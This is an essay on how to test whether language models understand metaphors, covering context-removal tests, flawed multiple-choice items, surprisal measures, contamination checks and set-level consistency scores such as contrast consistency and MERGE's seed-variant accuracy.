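Adding a second metaphor with the same meaning would show how much rewording alone lowers accuracy. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses ten sets of two metaphors and a literal sentence, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". If accuracy differs as much between the two metaphors as between either metaphor and the literal sentence, figurative wording is not the cause of the difference.

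The test also needs enough items to detect small effects. With 400 independent items in each cell and accuracy around 85 percent, the margin of error on each effect is about 3.6 points either way. A test of that size would easily detect the overlap effect in model A, but not reliably a metaphor effect as small as the one or two points that Qwen2.5-72B lost on natural text.

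## Removing the context and using new metaphors

Rewording an item can't show whether a model worked out a metaphor or remembered a literal word that often replaces it. A model that has learned to pair "attacked" with "criticized" will get most sentences about arguments right, however a tester words them. The tester can check for such stored pairs by asking for a literal equivalent of the word without the sentence. If the model gives the same answer with and without the sentence, it may have used a stored association both times.

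### The same word with and without its sentence

Ye and colleagues ran this test on about 2,900 sentences from MUNCH, each with one marked metaphorical word. Seven models listed twenty literal replacements for the word, once with the sentence and once without it. The models also listed metaphorical replacements for a literal word.

To compare the two lists, the researchers defined an Anchor Score. If the lists share at least one word, the score is 1. If they share none, it is the highest GloVe cosine between any word in one list and any word in the other. These are the averages, multiplied by 100:

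| Model | Metaphorical to literal | Literal to metaphorical |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 65.1 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that associations between metaphorical and literal words often stay the same whatever the context. They add that this doesn't prove the models ignored the context, because a word's usual associations and the sentence it appears in may lead to the same answer. If asked for literal equivalents of "attack", a person would probably list "criticize" with or without a sentence about an argument. The study has no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

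The scoring rule is another reason for caution, because one shared word out of twenty is enough for full marks. Suppose a model drew each list at random from the same pool of 100 loosely related words. The chance that the lists share at least one word would be

1 − C(80, 20) / C(100, 20) = 0.993

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. Seen this way, an average of 80 is rather low. If lists with no shared word score about 0.35 on average, DeepSeek-R1's 80.9 means that the lists shared a word for only about 71 percent of the sentences. For the rest, seeing the sentence changed all twenty words. The 0.35 is a guess, based on the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that Ye and colleagues report for most non-matching lists among novel metaphors.

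The researchers tested novel metaphors with DeepSeek-R1 only, using the MUNCH items with novelty scores above 0.3. Scores were lower than on the full set, but more than half of the items still scored 1, which they take as a sign that stored associations remain common even for new metaphors. The drop also suggests that the sentence matters more when the metaphor is less familiar.

When replacing metaphorical words with literal ones, all seven models scored lower on conversation than on academic prose. GPT-4 scored 71.2 on conversation and 84.9 on academic prose. Ye and colleagues, however, suggest that conversational metaphors may be more conventional and therefore have more stable associations.

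The Anchor Score also ignores whether any of the words are right. A tester can fix this by taking the model's first answer in each condition and checking it against the paraphrases that MUNCH's crowd workers wrote:

| Word alone | Word in its sentence | What the pair of answers suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Apt | Apt | A stored meaning would be enough |
| Inapt | Apt | The sentence helped |
| Apt | Inapt | Something in the sentence misled the model |
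| Inapt | Inapt | The model failed either way |

A model that gives "ate" for "devoured" on its own but "read" for "She devoured the novel" belongs in the second row. Items like this are the best evidence that a model uses context, but they could still receive the maximum Anchor Score if "consumed" appeared on both lists.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues made sentences ungrammatical by replacing the metaphorical word with a near-synonym of a different part of speech, then tested whether models could still detect the metaphor. For example, "The council appealed by case stated" became "The council complainant by case stated". GPT-4's accuracy rose from 34.7 to 43.7 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 28.7 to 46.4 percent. The researchers suggest that models treat odd grammar as a sign of metaphor. However, only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences had a usable replacement, and those may have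 been easier, which could explain part of the increase.

### Four options but only two meanings

Ye and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test based on Fig-QA's paired metaphors. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", the options were:

- The blanket keeps me really cozy.
- The blanket does not keep me warm.
- The blanket makes me feel quite warm.
- The blanket keeps me very warm.

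The second option is correct. The fourth is the correct answer for the metaphor's twin, and the first and third paraphrase the fourth. Five of the seven models scored between 50.8 and 51.7 percent, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.3 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0 percent. Ye and colleagues call these scores near chance.

With four options, random guessing scores 25 percent, so the models did about twice as well as that. But three of the options mean nearly the same thing, so chance depends on how a model guesses:

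| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the four sentences at random | 25% |
| Toss a coin between "warm" and "not warm", then pick a sentence with that meaning | 50% |
| Follow a word that both twins share, such as "insulating" | 50% |
| Pick the sentence that differs from the other three | 100% |

"Near chance" is therefore accurate only for a model that detects the two meanings but cannot identify the right one. The problem in the last row is more serious because the right answer is always the odd one out, so a model could get every item right without reading the metaphor.

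These models could probably tell which meaning was right. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) reports that GPT-4 got 91.3 percent of 1,146 items right on the ordinary two-option version of Fig-QA. GPT-4 scored 50.8 percent on the four-option version, but adding two paraphrases of the wrong answer shouldn't lower a model's score by 40 points. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar gap. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) simplified 130 sets of Fig-QA sentences to the form "The politician is a wall" and tested whether eight open models could judge if a paraphrase was apt. Llama-3.1-8B was right 73 percent of the time, and the eight models ranged from 70 to 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

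The prompts differed, and the versions of GPT-4 may have too, but a fault in the items or the answer key seems a more likely cause of such a large gap. Comparing the models' answers item by item would help settle this, because the strongest models would tend to agree on the same "wrong" answers if the key were wrong, whereas models that were guessing would often disagree with each other.

A better version of the test would have two sentences for each meaning and accept either correct sentence. Chance accuracy would then be 50 percent however the model guessed, and no option would stand out.

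### When one word in the sentence takes over

A model can also go wrong by relying too heavily on one word of the context. Wachowiak and Gromann (2023), in *Does GPT-3 Grasp Metaphors?*, call such words trigger words. They gave GPT-3 a sentence and its target domain and asked for the source domain. For "You are wasting my time", with time as the target, a correct answer would be money or a resource. With twelve worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered correctly for 65 percent of the English sentences.

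For "The arms race", GPT-3 answered that competition is war. The metaphor is in "race", but the model was apparently led to war by "arms", which refers literally to weapons. Similarly, GPT-3 gave animals as the source domain for sentences containing "bullish mindset" or "trough of poverty".

Trigger words accounted for 21 percent of GPT-3's errors in English, or about 7 percent of all the English items. GPT-3 more often named a wrong source domain that nothing in the sentence suggested (27 percent of errors) or took a metaphor for literal language (25 percent). These figures are approximate, because the two researchers judged the answers themselves and agreed only moderately on which were right (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so the kinds of error it made are more useful than their frequency.

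Removing the context doesn't detect this error, because a model misled by "arms" would give one answer for "race" alone and another for "arms race". Its Anchor Score could therefore be low, as if it were using the context well. Changing the suspected word works better. "The space race" has the same source domain as "the arms race" but doesn't mention weapons. If a model answers "a running contest" for "the space race" and "war" for "the arms race", the word "arms" is the likely cause.

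### Whether remembering a meaning counts as understanding

A test might show that a model retrieves "criticize" whenever it sees "attack" in a text about an argument. The case for counting this as understanding comes from psychology. In *The Career of Metaphor*, Bowdle and Gentner (2005) argue that people process a metaphor differently as it becomes established. In a novel metaphor such as "Science is a glacier," "glacier" has no settled figurative meaning, so a reader has to compare science with a real glacier and work out that both move slowly but steadily. In a conventional metaphor such as "A gene is a blueprint," "blueprint" already has a second meaning, anything that provides a plan, which a reader can apply directly.

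Bowdle and Gentner tested this by timing 32 students, who pressed a key when they understood a statement and then typed what it meant. The students took longer to understand novel statements than conventional ones, which they understood as fast as literal sentences. They also understood novel statements faster as similes ("Science is like a glacier", 2.87 seconds on average) than as metaphors ("Science is a glacier", 3.25 seconds). Bowdle and Gentner's explanation is that readers make a comparison when they see "like", but when they see "is" they look for an established figurative meaning, which a novel metaphor doesn't have yet.

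If they are right, people often understand "attack" by retrieving a stored meaning, and it would be unfair to fault a model for doing the same. But the theory is disputed. *Roosters, Robins, and Alarm Clocks* (2006) tests whether conventionality or aptness (how well the comparison suits its target) better explains how people process metaphors, and presents evidence for aptness. This matters to test builders because new metaphors are often less apt. If a model does worse on them, the cause may be poor aptness rather than novelty.

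Other researchers want a test to require a mapping between the two domains. Wachowiak and Gromann asked for source domains because they thought only this would truly probe a model's knowledge of metaphor. Bowdle and Gentner's own account of novel metaphors shows what a mapping involves. In "Socrates was a midwife", the reader matches Socrates with the midwife, the student with the mother and the idea with the child. The reader then infers that the idea was developing inside the student all along, as the child was inside the mother. The metaphor therefore means that Socrates helped students bring out ideas they already had, which no single replacement for "midwife" fully expresses.

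I think both sides are right about different claims. Someone testing whether a model can read a newspaper should include conventional metaphors and accept that the model may retrieve their stored meanings, but the claim that a model can work out new metaphors has to be tested on new ones. In both cases, the model must choose the meaning that fits the sentence. "Devoured" has one stored meaning for novels and another for sandwiches, and anyone would count using the wrong one as a failure.

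### Changing the target instead of removing it

Bowdle and Gentner also give two metaphors that are a good test of context. "A child is a snowflake" suggests that every child is unique, while "Youth is a snowflake" suggests that youth doesn't last. A model with only one stored meaning for "snowflake" will get one of them wrong.

A model could still answer correctly from the target alone, because people often describe youth as fleeting and children as unique without mentioning snow. The tester therefore needs to run each item with the source word hidden and again with the target hidden. The best items are those that a model gets right only when given both.

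Probabilities can measure this more finely than written answers. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, recommends measuring surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible answer. One of his reasons is that written reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards. Katz applies the method to rating scales, but it also suits the snowflake pair. Let *S*(*a* | *t*) be the surprisal of answer *a* after a sentence with target *t*, and calculate

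*D* = [*S*(unique | youth) − *S*(fleeting | youth)] − [*S*(unique | child) − *S*(fleeting | child)]

*D* is positive if changing the target moves the model toward the right meaning. If "unique" is a more common word than "fleeting", that affects both brackets equally and cancels out. The tester then calculates the same quantity, *D*₀, for sentences without the snowflake, such as "Youth is something that is ...". *D* − *D*₀ measures what the metaphor adds.

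In an invented example, measured in bits:

| Sentence | "unique" | "fleeting" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth, with "snowflake" | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Child, with "snowflake" | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Youth, without it | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Child, without it | 6 | 9 | −3 |

Here *D* is 8 and *D*₀ is 6, so most of the effect comes from the words "youth" and "child". The metaphor adds only 2 bits. A tester who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the model understood both metaphors very well. The test would need many pairs, because the exact wording of the answers also affects their probability.

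### Explaining new metaphors in free text

With all of these methods, the tester still has to write the possible answers. The alternative is to ask the model to explain a metaphor in its own words. The study by Ichien and colleagues is strong evidence that a model can do this well with metaphors that were probably new to it.

A literary expert picked out the metaphors in more than 65 Serbian poems from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The researchers put them in a standard form and had them translated into English, which produced 55 items such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre" and "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse". They asked GPT-4 and 39 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to interpret each "expression", without telling them that it was a metaphor. They also told GPT-4 to answer in a single short sentence, because its answers tended to be longer than the students'.

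Three other students scored the interpretations without knowing that a model had written some of them. They gave 2 points if the interpretation aptly applied properties of the source to the target, 1 if the properties seemed less appropriate, and 0 if it made no comparison or was blank. GPT-4 had a higher average score than any of the 39 students.

The result is impressive, but the comparison was not very demanding, since the students took part for course credit and may not have tried hard. GPT-4 counted as a single participant, and its lead over the students was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Still, the study showed that GPT-4, in March 2023, could write interpretations that readers found at least as good as a typical student's, and current models are much more capable.

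### Whether GPT-4 had seen the metaphors

Ichien and colleagues checked in several ways whether the test items were in GPT-4's training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-4 recognized one of their earlier papers about the metaphors but couldn't quote any of them. When given the list of Serbian poems, it responded that it could analyze 14. The researchers then removed the lines with the metaphors from those 14 poems and asked GPT-4 to fill them in, and it generated new lines every time.

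They also searched Google for the exact English wording of each metaphor and found 19 of the 55 in texts from before 2022. "Love is radiance", for example, appeared in an unrelated poem. GPT-4 scored higher on these 19 than on the rest, but so did the students, and GPT-4's lead over them was about the same on both sets of metaphors. If GPT-4 had been reproducing interpretations from its training data, its lead should have been larger on the metaphors that were online. But with so few metaphors, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

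A metaphor with new wording may still make a familiar comparison. Writers have compared love to light for centuries, so a model that had never seen "Love is radiance" would still have seen thousands of similar sentences. Searching for the exact phrase can't rule out that those sentences helped the model interpret it.

The researchers therefore also used eight short English poems, six unpublished and two published after GPT-4's training data ended. This protects against contamination better than a search does. A poet and editor graded GPT-4's interpretations without knowing their origin, and rated seven "excellent" and one "good". The poets themselves also confirmed that the interpretations of seven of the poems were accurate. However, the grader had written three of the poems, and one of the researchers had written three others.

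### Reversed metaphors

Ichien and colleagues also reversed each metaphor, so that "Love is radiance" became "Radiance is love". People often interpret a reversed metaphor as if it were in the original order. The students did this 50 percent of the time and GPT-4 56 percent, and both tended to do it for the same metaphors (correlation 0.79). The researchers take this to suggest that GPT-4, like people, assumes that a speaker is trying to say something sensible.

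Another possible explanation is that the model made little use of word order. "Love is radiance" and "Radiance is love" contain the same words, so such a model would interpret both the same way. It can't have ignored order altogether, or it would have restored the original meaning nearly every time. But the result doesn't distinguish sensible repair from partial neglect of word order. The close match with the students makes repair more plausible, unless the students also overlooked the order of the words.

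That match with people's errors is at least a change from GPT-3. In *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, a fine-tuned GPT-3 made only 13 of the 64 errors that people made on Fig-QA. It also made errors that people didn't, such as taking "The ball is a big red sun" to mean that the ball was small.

### Ratings as a comparison with people

More recent comparisons often ask models to rate figurative language instead of explaining it. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, found that models best reproduced people's ratings of qualities that depend on how often words occur together, such as familiarity. They were less accurate on aptness, which depends on how the two halves of the metaphor fit each other. One would expect this pattern from models that rely partly on association.

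A model's average ratings of figurative sentences can also correlate with people's even when the model differs from people in which sentences it rates alike. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students and six models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning a sentence was. GPT-4's average ratings correlated strongly with the students', mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. When the researchers compared which sentences each group rated alike, the models matched the students less well, especially for idioms and slang. Using a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model instead of a 9-billion-parameter one made little difference.

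### Finding metaphors that a model hasn't seen

For anyone building a test with free explanations, the first difficulty is getting good new metaphors. The main sources all have drawbacks:

| Source | Speaks for it | Speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished poems | Good metaphors, and the poet can confirm the meaning | Few are available |
| Translations of little-known poems | Good metaphors that readers can rate in advance | Similar lines may be online in English |
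| Crowd workers | Cheap and plentiful | Workers reuse familiar comparisons |
| The researchers themselves | Full control over the wording | Often less apt than a poet's |

Wherever the metaphors come from, people should rate them for aptness and familiarity before any model is tested on them. The tester can then compare new and conventional metaphors that are equally apt. Familiarity may make little difference. In *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (2022), the smaller of the GPT-3 models chose about equally good paraphrases for the 30 most familiar and the 30 least familiar metaphors, though a weak model may have done poorly on both.

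New items should also be more recent than the model's training data. Ichien and colleagues could argue that GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorized Fig-QA because its training data ended in September 2021 and the dataset appeared in June 2022, but that argument doesn't work for models trained since. The tester should therefore keep some of the new items private for testing later models.

### Grading explanations

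People should grade the explanations without knowing who wrote them. Removing names isn't enough, because models have recognizable habits, such as starting with "This suggests that". The poet who graded GPT-4's interpretations eventually guessed that the critic "relies on a formula and perhaps is an AI program". To hide such clues, the tester can give everyone the same length limit and have an editor remove stock openings from all the answers. Several graders should score each answer so that the tester can report how well they agree.

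Another model can do the grading if the tester checks it first. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) examines GPT models as raters of metaphors and requires that their ratings agree with people's and stay about the same when the models rate the same items again. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong rating every time.

Automatic measures of similarity need even more care. Ye and colleagues turned models' interpretations of Fig-QA metaphors into vectors and measured how far each lay from a plane through three points: the human interpretation of the metaphor, the human interpretation of its twin, and a literal paraphrase written by the model. Because the twins usually have opposite meanings, an interpretation that says a blanket is very warm, when the metaphor means it is useless, can lie exactly on the plane and get a perfect distance of zero.

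In practice, this didn't seem to happen often. A human judge looked at 25 interpretations by o3-mini that lay close to the plane and marked 24 as correct. If o3-mini had been guessing between opposite meanings, only 12 or 13 should have been correct. This is further evidence that something was wrong with the four-option test, where it scored 50.9 percent. The measure did find some real failures. One interpretation far from the plane was of "The monks had the honor of a lawyer", which means that they had very little honor. The model wrote that they "had the privilege of legal representation".

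### Fluent explanations that say little

A model can still match words when it writes its own explanation. GPT-4's interpretation of "A cemetery is a sad theatre" begins by calling the cemetery "a melancholic stage". This only replaces words with similar ones, since "melancholic" is a synonym of "sad" and a stage is part of a theatre. But the rest of the sentence mentions the final acts of life and the loved ones who gather to mourn, which connects the dead with the end of a play and the mourners with an audience. A good scoring guide should give credit for those connections and none for the substitutions.

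GPT-4's interpretation of "Love is radiance" as "Love is the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives" is weaker. It explains one metaphor of light with another and would fit "Love is a lamp" or "Love is the sun" just as well. To catch stock responses like this, the tester can show graders an explanation with the metaphor hidden and ask which of five metaphors it belongs to. All five should have the same target, or graders could identify the metaphor from the word "love" alone. If graders can't tell, the explanation isn't specific enough to the metaphor.

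A model may also write a good explanation and then fail to use it. In the 2022 study of prompts, a GPT-3 model had to choose a paraphrase for a metaphor comparing love to a flower. It wrote that a flower is beautiful, then chose "Love is an emotion" over "Love is beautiful and grows". Follow-up questions can expose this gap. After GPT-4 had interpreted a poem about a skimming stone, Ichien and colleagues asked whether the speaker was more like the child or the stone. GPT-4 answered that the speaker starts as the child watching and becomes the stone, which is what the poet meant. A tester can prepare a few questions like this for every metaphor, with answers that follow from the mapping but don't appear in its usual summary.

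## Scoring sets of variants instead of single items

On a test of 100 minimal pairs, a model that ignores the changed words scores 50 percent on items but completes no pairs.

Average accuracy can hide whether a model ignores the word that changes within a pair. Consider two models tested on 100 pairs. The first gets both items right in 50 pairs and ignores the changed word in the other 50, so it gets one item right in each of those. The second gets both items right in 75 pairs and both wrong in 25. Both models have an average accuracy of 75 percent, but pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both items right, is 50 percent for the first and 75 percent for the second. Tossing a coin for each item would give a pair accuracy of about 25 percent, so a pair accuracy close to zero suggests a fixed preference rather than guessing.

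### How many complete pairs to expect

If a model gets a share *a* of the items right, its pair accuracy is at most *a* and at least 2*a* − 1, or zero if that is negative. If the right answers were spread randomly across items, pair accuracy would be about *a*².

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this into a measure called relative consistency. For *n* pairs and *k* right answers, they calculate the probability that exactly *c* pairs are complete when every arrangement of the right answers is equally likely:

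P(*c*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *k* − 2*c*) × 2^(*k* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *k*)

The numerator counts the ways to choose the complete pairs, then the half-right pairs, then which half is right in each of those. Relative consistency is the total probability that the same number of right answers, placed at random, would complete no more pairs than the model did. With 150 of 200 items right and 55 complete pairs, relative consistency is 37 percent. With 130 items right and 45 complete pairs, it is 93 percent, because random placement would complete about 42 pairs on average.

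Two older models in their analysis had almost the same pair accuracy. One was a grammatical parser that had to decide, for example, whether "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks". It got 55.3 percent of items right, but got both items right in only 17.3 percent of pairs. If its correct answers had been spread at random, it would have completed about 31 percent of pairs, so its relative consistency was close to zero. The parser apparently preferred one attachment and chose it regardless of the phrase. The other, a reading-comprehension model, completed 17.6 percent of pairs with only 40.1 percent of items right, for a relative consistency of 97.8 percent.

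The calculation treats all items as equally difficult. In real tests, some pairs are easier than others, and this alone makes right answers cluster in the easier pairs. A low value is therefore more informative than a high one.

### Sets larger than two

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extend pair accuracy to sets of any size. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original that the experts edited. These are three of their ten results, with models of the time:

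| Dataset | Average set size, with original | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2.0 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| NLVR2 (sentences about photographs) | 3.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 5.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

Larger sets are harder to get entirely right, so consistency scores from tests with different set sizes aren't comparable. The edits don't seem to have made the items much harder for people. On four datasets, the researchers' accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points when they answered items that colleagues had edited.

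Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing a set shows that the model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but passing it can't show that the model would handle every other edit.

A model can still pass a whole set by using a cue that reveals the answer to every item. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deleted the two candidate nouns from Winograd sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A RoBERTa model still got both items right in 40 percent of the pairs, well above the 25 percent expected by chance. With the full sentences, it got 90 percent of items and 79 percent of pairs right. Partial-input baselines therefore need the same set-level scoring as the model.

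DICE, a test of idioms, shows both the value of group scoring and this weakness. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, collected literal and figurative sentences for 402 idioms, keeping the idiom's form the same. Carpenters advise against sanding wood "against the grain", for instance, while giving in to duty can also go "against the grain". The model has to label each use literal or figurative. Strict consistency requires every sentence for an idiom to be right. The averages over three prompts were:

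| Model | Accuracy | Strict consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 50.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 88.5% | 60.4% |

Flan-T5-Small called nearly everything literal, a bias that shows up fully under strict consistency scoring. Any imperfect model loses points under this scoring, though Mi and colleagues take the larger models' drops as a sign that they rely on shallow rules. With two to six sentences per idiom, a model that had an independent 88.5 percent chance of getting each sentence right would get every sentence right for only about 54 percent of the idioms, and Llama 3.1 did better than that.

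Group scoring also doesn't prevent a model from using length or style to label all of an idiom's sentences in DICE correctly. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28.

### How MERGE makes its variants

The sets described so far contain items with different right answers. A set can instead keep the right answer fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, as *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025; revised 2026) does for NLI.

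They call the original item a seed. Their program looks for a noun, verb or adjective that the premise and hypothesis share, and replaces it in both. One seed has the premise "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" and the hypothesis "A yellow dog is running outdoors". Changing "yellow" to "teenage" in both sentences keeps the grammar, the word overlap and the reason the hypothesis follows.

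The replacements come from language models trained to fill in blanks, including BERT and RoBERTa, each of which suggested 200 words per blank. A suggestion had to pass several filters:

- The model that suggested it considered it at least as probable in that position as the original word.
- It was the same part of speech.
- It did not already occur in the premise or hypothesis. Otherwise, changing "boy" to "poodle" in a sentence about two poodles and a boy could change the right label.
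- It passed in both the premise and the hypothesis, though different models could suggest it for each.

The researchers kept seeds with at least 20 variants, which left 2,222 seeds from SNLI and 3,663 and 4,016 from MNLI's two development sets. They then drew 20 variants at random for each part of speech and repeated the draw ten times.

The researchers gave each variant two scores from 1 to 5, one for fluency and one for whether the original reasoning still held, and counted a total of 9 or 10 as good. In the first round they rated 900 variants. Two raters scored the 300 from SNLI independently and agreed well (0.77 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect). BART, one of the models supplying words, had produced more of the bad variants, so they dropped its suggestions. In a second round of 100 variants per dataset, 91 percent were good for SNLI, and 100 and 98 percent for the two MNLI sets. Variants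 in this round lost points only for fluency.

GPT-5.3 also checked the 800 MNLI variants that only one person had rated. It flagged 18, but the researchers judged only one of them implausible: a sentence about riding a mule to "wau" instead of to school.

### The correctness threshold

MERGE's score is seed-variant accuracy. Let *rᵢ* be the share of seed *i*'s variants that the model gets right, and *N* the number of seeds. For a correctness threshold *t*,

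SV(*t*) = (number of seeds with *rᵢ* ≥ *t*) / *N*

At a threshold of 100 percent, a seed counts only if all its variants are right. Here is how three invented models with the same item accuracy score with 20 variants per seed:

| Model | Item accuracy | SV at 90% | SV at 95% | SV at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 18 of 20 right on every seed | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B: all 20 right on 90% of seeds, none on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
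| C: each variant right with probability 0.9, independently | 90% | 68% | 39% | 12% |

Model B fails on particular seeds, perhaps because they require a kind of inference it can't do. Model A gets two variants of every seed wrong and the rest right. Item accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models, and a tester who saw only the score at 100 percent might conclude that A understands nothing.

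The measure comes from *SpaceNLI* (Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter, 2023), a test of spatial reasoning with 160 sentence patterns and 200 items per pattern. A DeBERTa model had the highest item accuracy, 66.5 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for an ALBERT model. But when a pattern counted as solved only if the model got at least 95 percent of its items right, ALBERT solved 48.1 percent of the patterns and DeBERTa 44.4 percent. Many of DeBERTa's extra correct answers came from patterns that it solved only some of the time.

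### What happened on MERGE

Zgreabăn and colleagues tested 17 models trained for NLI, from BERT to a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. They also tested two general language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with six examples in the prompt. The models did about as well on the variants as on the seeds when each variant was scored separately.

The models looked weaker when measured by seed-variant accuracy. For most models, this score matched accuracy on the original seeds at a threshold of around 50 percent, and for none was the matching threshold above 58 percent. At thresholds of 60 percent and higher, the models scored significantly lower than on the seeds, and the two general models' scores fell especially steeply. Models generally had more trouble with replaced verbs than with replaced nouns, and more with nouns than with adjectives, though the order of verbs and nouns varied with the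 dataset and threshold. Models did no better when the replacement words came from a model with the same architecture.

Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly. The falling scores support this, but the matching threshold of about 50 percent is weak evidence. Seed-variant accuracy, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100 percent, equals item accuracy on the variants. If the models are as accurate on the variants as on the seeds, the curve of seed-variant accuracy against threshold must start above that level and end below it, unless the models get each seed's variants all right or all wrong. A crossing near the middle is therefore unsurprising whether the curve falls by two points or by sixty.

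The matching threshold can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model D gets all 20 variants right on 88 percent of seeds, ten right on 4 percent and none on the other 8 percent. Its item accuracy is 90 percent and its score at the strictest threshold is 88 percent. If both models get 90 percent of the original seeds right, D's matching threshold is 50 percent and model A's is 90 percent, although A never gets all 20 variants of a seed right. The whole curve, or the scores at two or three thresholds chosen in advance, would be more informative.

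### What inconsistency is evidence of

If a model's answer changes when "yellow" becomes "teenage", the answer depends on something irrelevant to the inference. That is a fault, but it is not evidence that the model relies on word overlap. MERGE is designed to keep overlap the same, so a model that used only overlap would answer all 20 variants of a seed alike, and its matching threshold would be 100 percent. Other cues remain available. Models given only the hypotheses got 57 percent of the SNLI variants and 51 percent of the MNLI variants right, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

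Strict thresholds also penalize a model for errors in the test. If 5 percent of labels are wrong at random, a model that always answers correctly will get a perfect score on only 36 percent of 20-variant sets. If passing a set requires a score of only 90 percent, the model will pass 92 percent of them. MERGE's labels seem better than that, but 9 percent of the SNLI variants in the second check were not fully fluent. If those are spread at random, about 85 percent of SNLI seeds have at least one awkward variant.

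An error in a seed's label affects the whole set. In one SNLI item, a man and a lady sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of "their latest novel". Three of five annotators marked this as entailed, although the books in the premise may not be novels or their latest. A model that correctly answers "neutral" is marked wrong on every variant. Every NLI model failed on this seed.

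Some changes in a model's answers are random, because language models often sample their output. Faghih and colleagues make the model's output deterministic, so that any differences come from the wording. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, just to get less noisy scores, because doing so can change the model's behavior and its average score. Asking the identical question several times shows how much the answers vary by chance, without changing the temperature. If they vary as much as they do across different wordings, the wording isn't the cause.

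### Group scoring for a metaphor test

A metaphor test needs to vary both the context and the presentation, but it shouldn't score them the same way. When a change of context changes the right answer, a model that understands the metaphor must change its answer too. Changing the prompt or the order of the options shouldn't affect which answer the model chooses, but an occasional error there is less serious.

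For "devoured", four contexts give each answer twice:

| Context | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The woman devoured the novel | read |
| The student devoured the biography | read |
| The puppy devoured the novel | ate |
| The woman devoured the sandwich | ate |

The tester then presents each context with two pairs of replacement words ("read" or "ate", "read eagerly" or "ate greedily"), in both orders and with two prompts. That makes eight versions of each context and 32 items for the metaphor. A model passes a context if it gets at least seven of the eight versions right, which allows one error across changes in wording, order and prompt that shouldn't matter. It passes the metaphor only if it passes all four contexts, which differ in ways that should matter.

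Simple rules earn a good deal of credit on single items, as blind strategies did on MUNCH, but none here passes the set:

| Rule | Items right | Contexts passed | Metaphor passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the reading verb | 50% | 2 of 4 | no |
| Always choose the first option | 50% | 0 of 4 | no |
| Books are read and food is eaten | 75% | 3 of 4 | no |
| People read and animals eat | 75% | 3 of 4 | no |

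The tester should also report accuracy separately for each context, word pair, order and prompt. If a model fails only with "read eagerly" and "ate greedily", the wording of those options may be at fault. Janeiro and colleagues would score each option by its most probable paraphrase, because they want to know whether the model has the knowledge in any form. That is reasonable for a test of facts, but a claim that a model's interpretation stays the same when the wording varies needs the stricter count.

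The margin of error has to reflect the number of metaphors, because 32 questions about "devoured" provide much less evidence than 32 independent questions would. The simplest method is to average the scores for each metaphor's questions and treat the averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, does this for prompts about 42 symptoms, with each questionnaire item reworded five times. The standard error is *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the group averages and *n* is the number of groups. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice the standard error.

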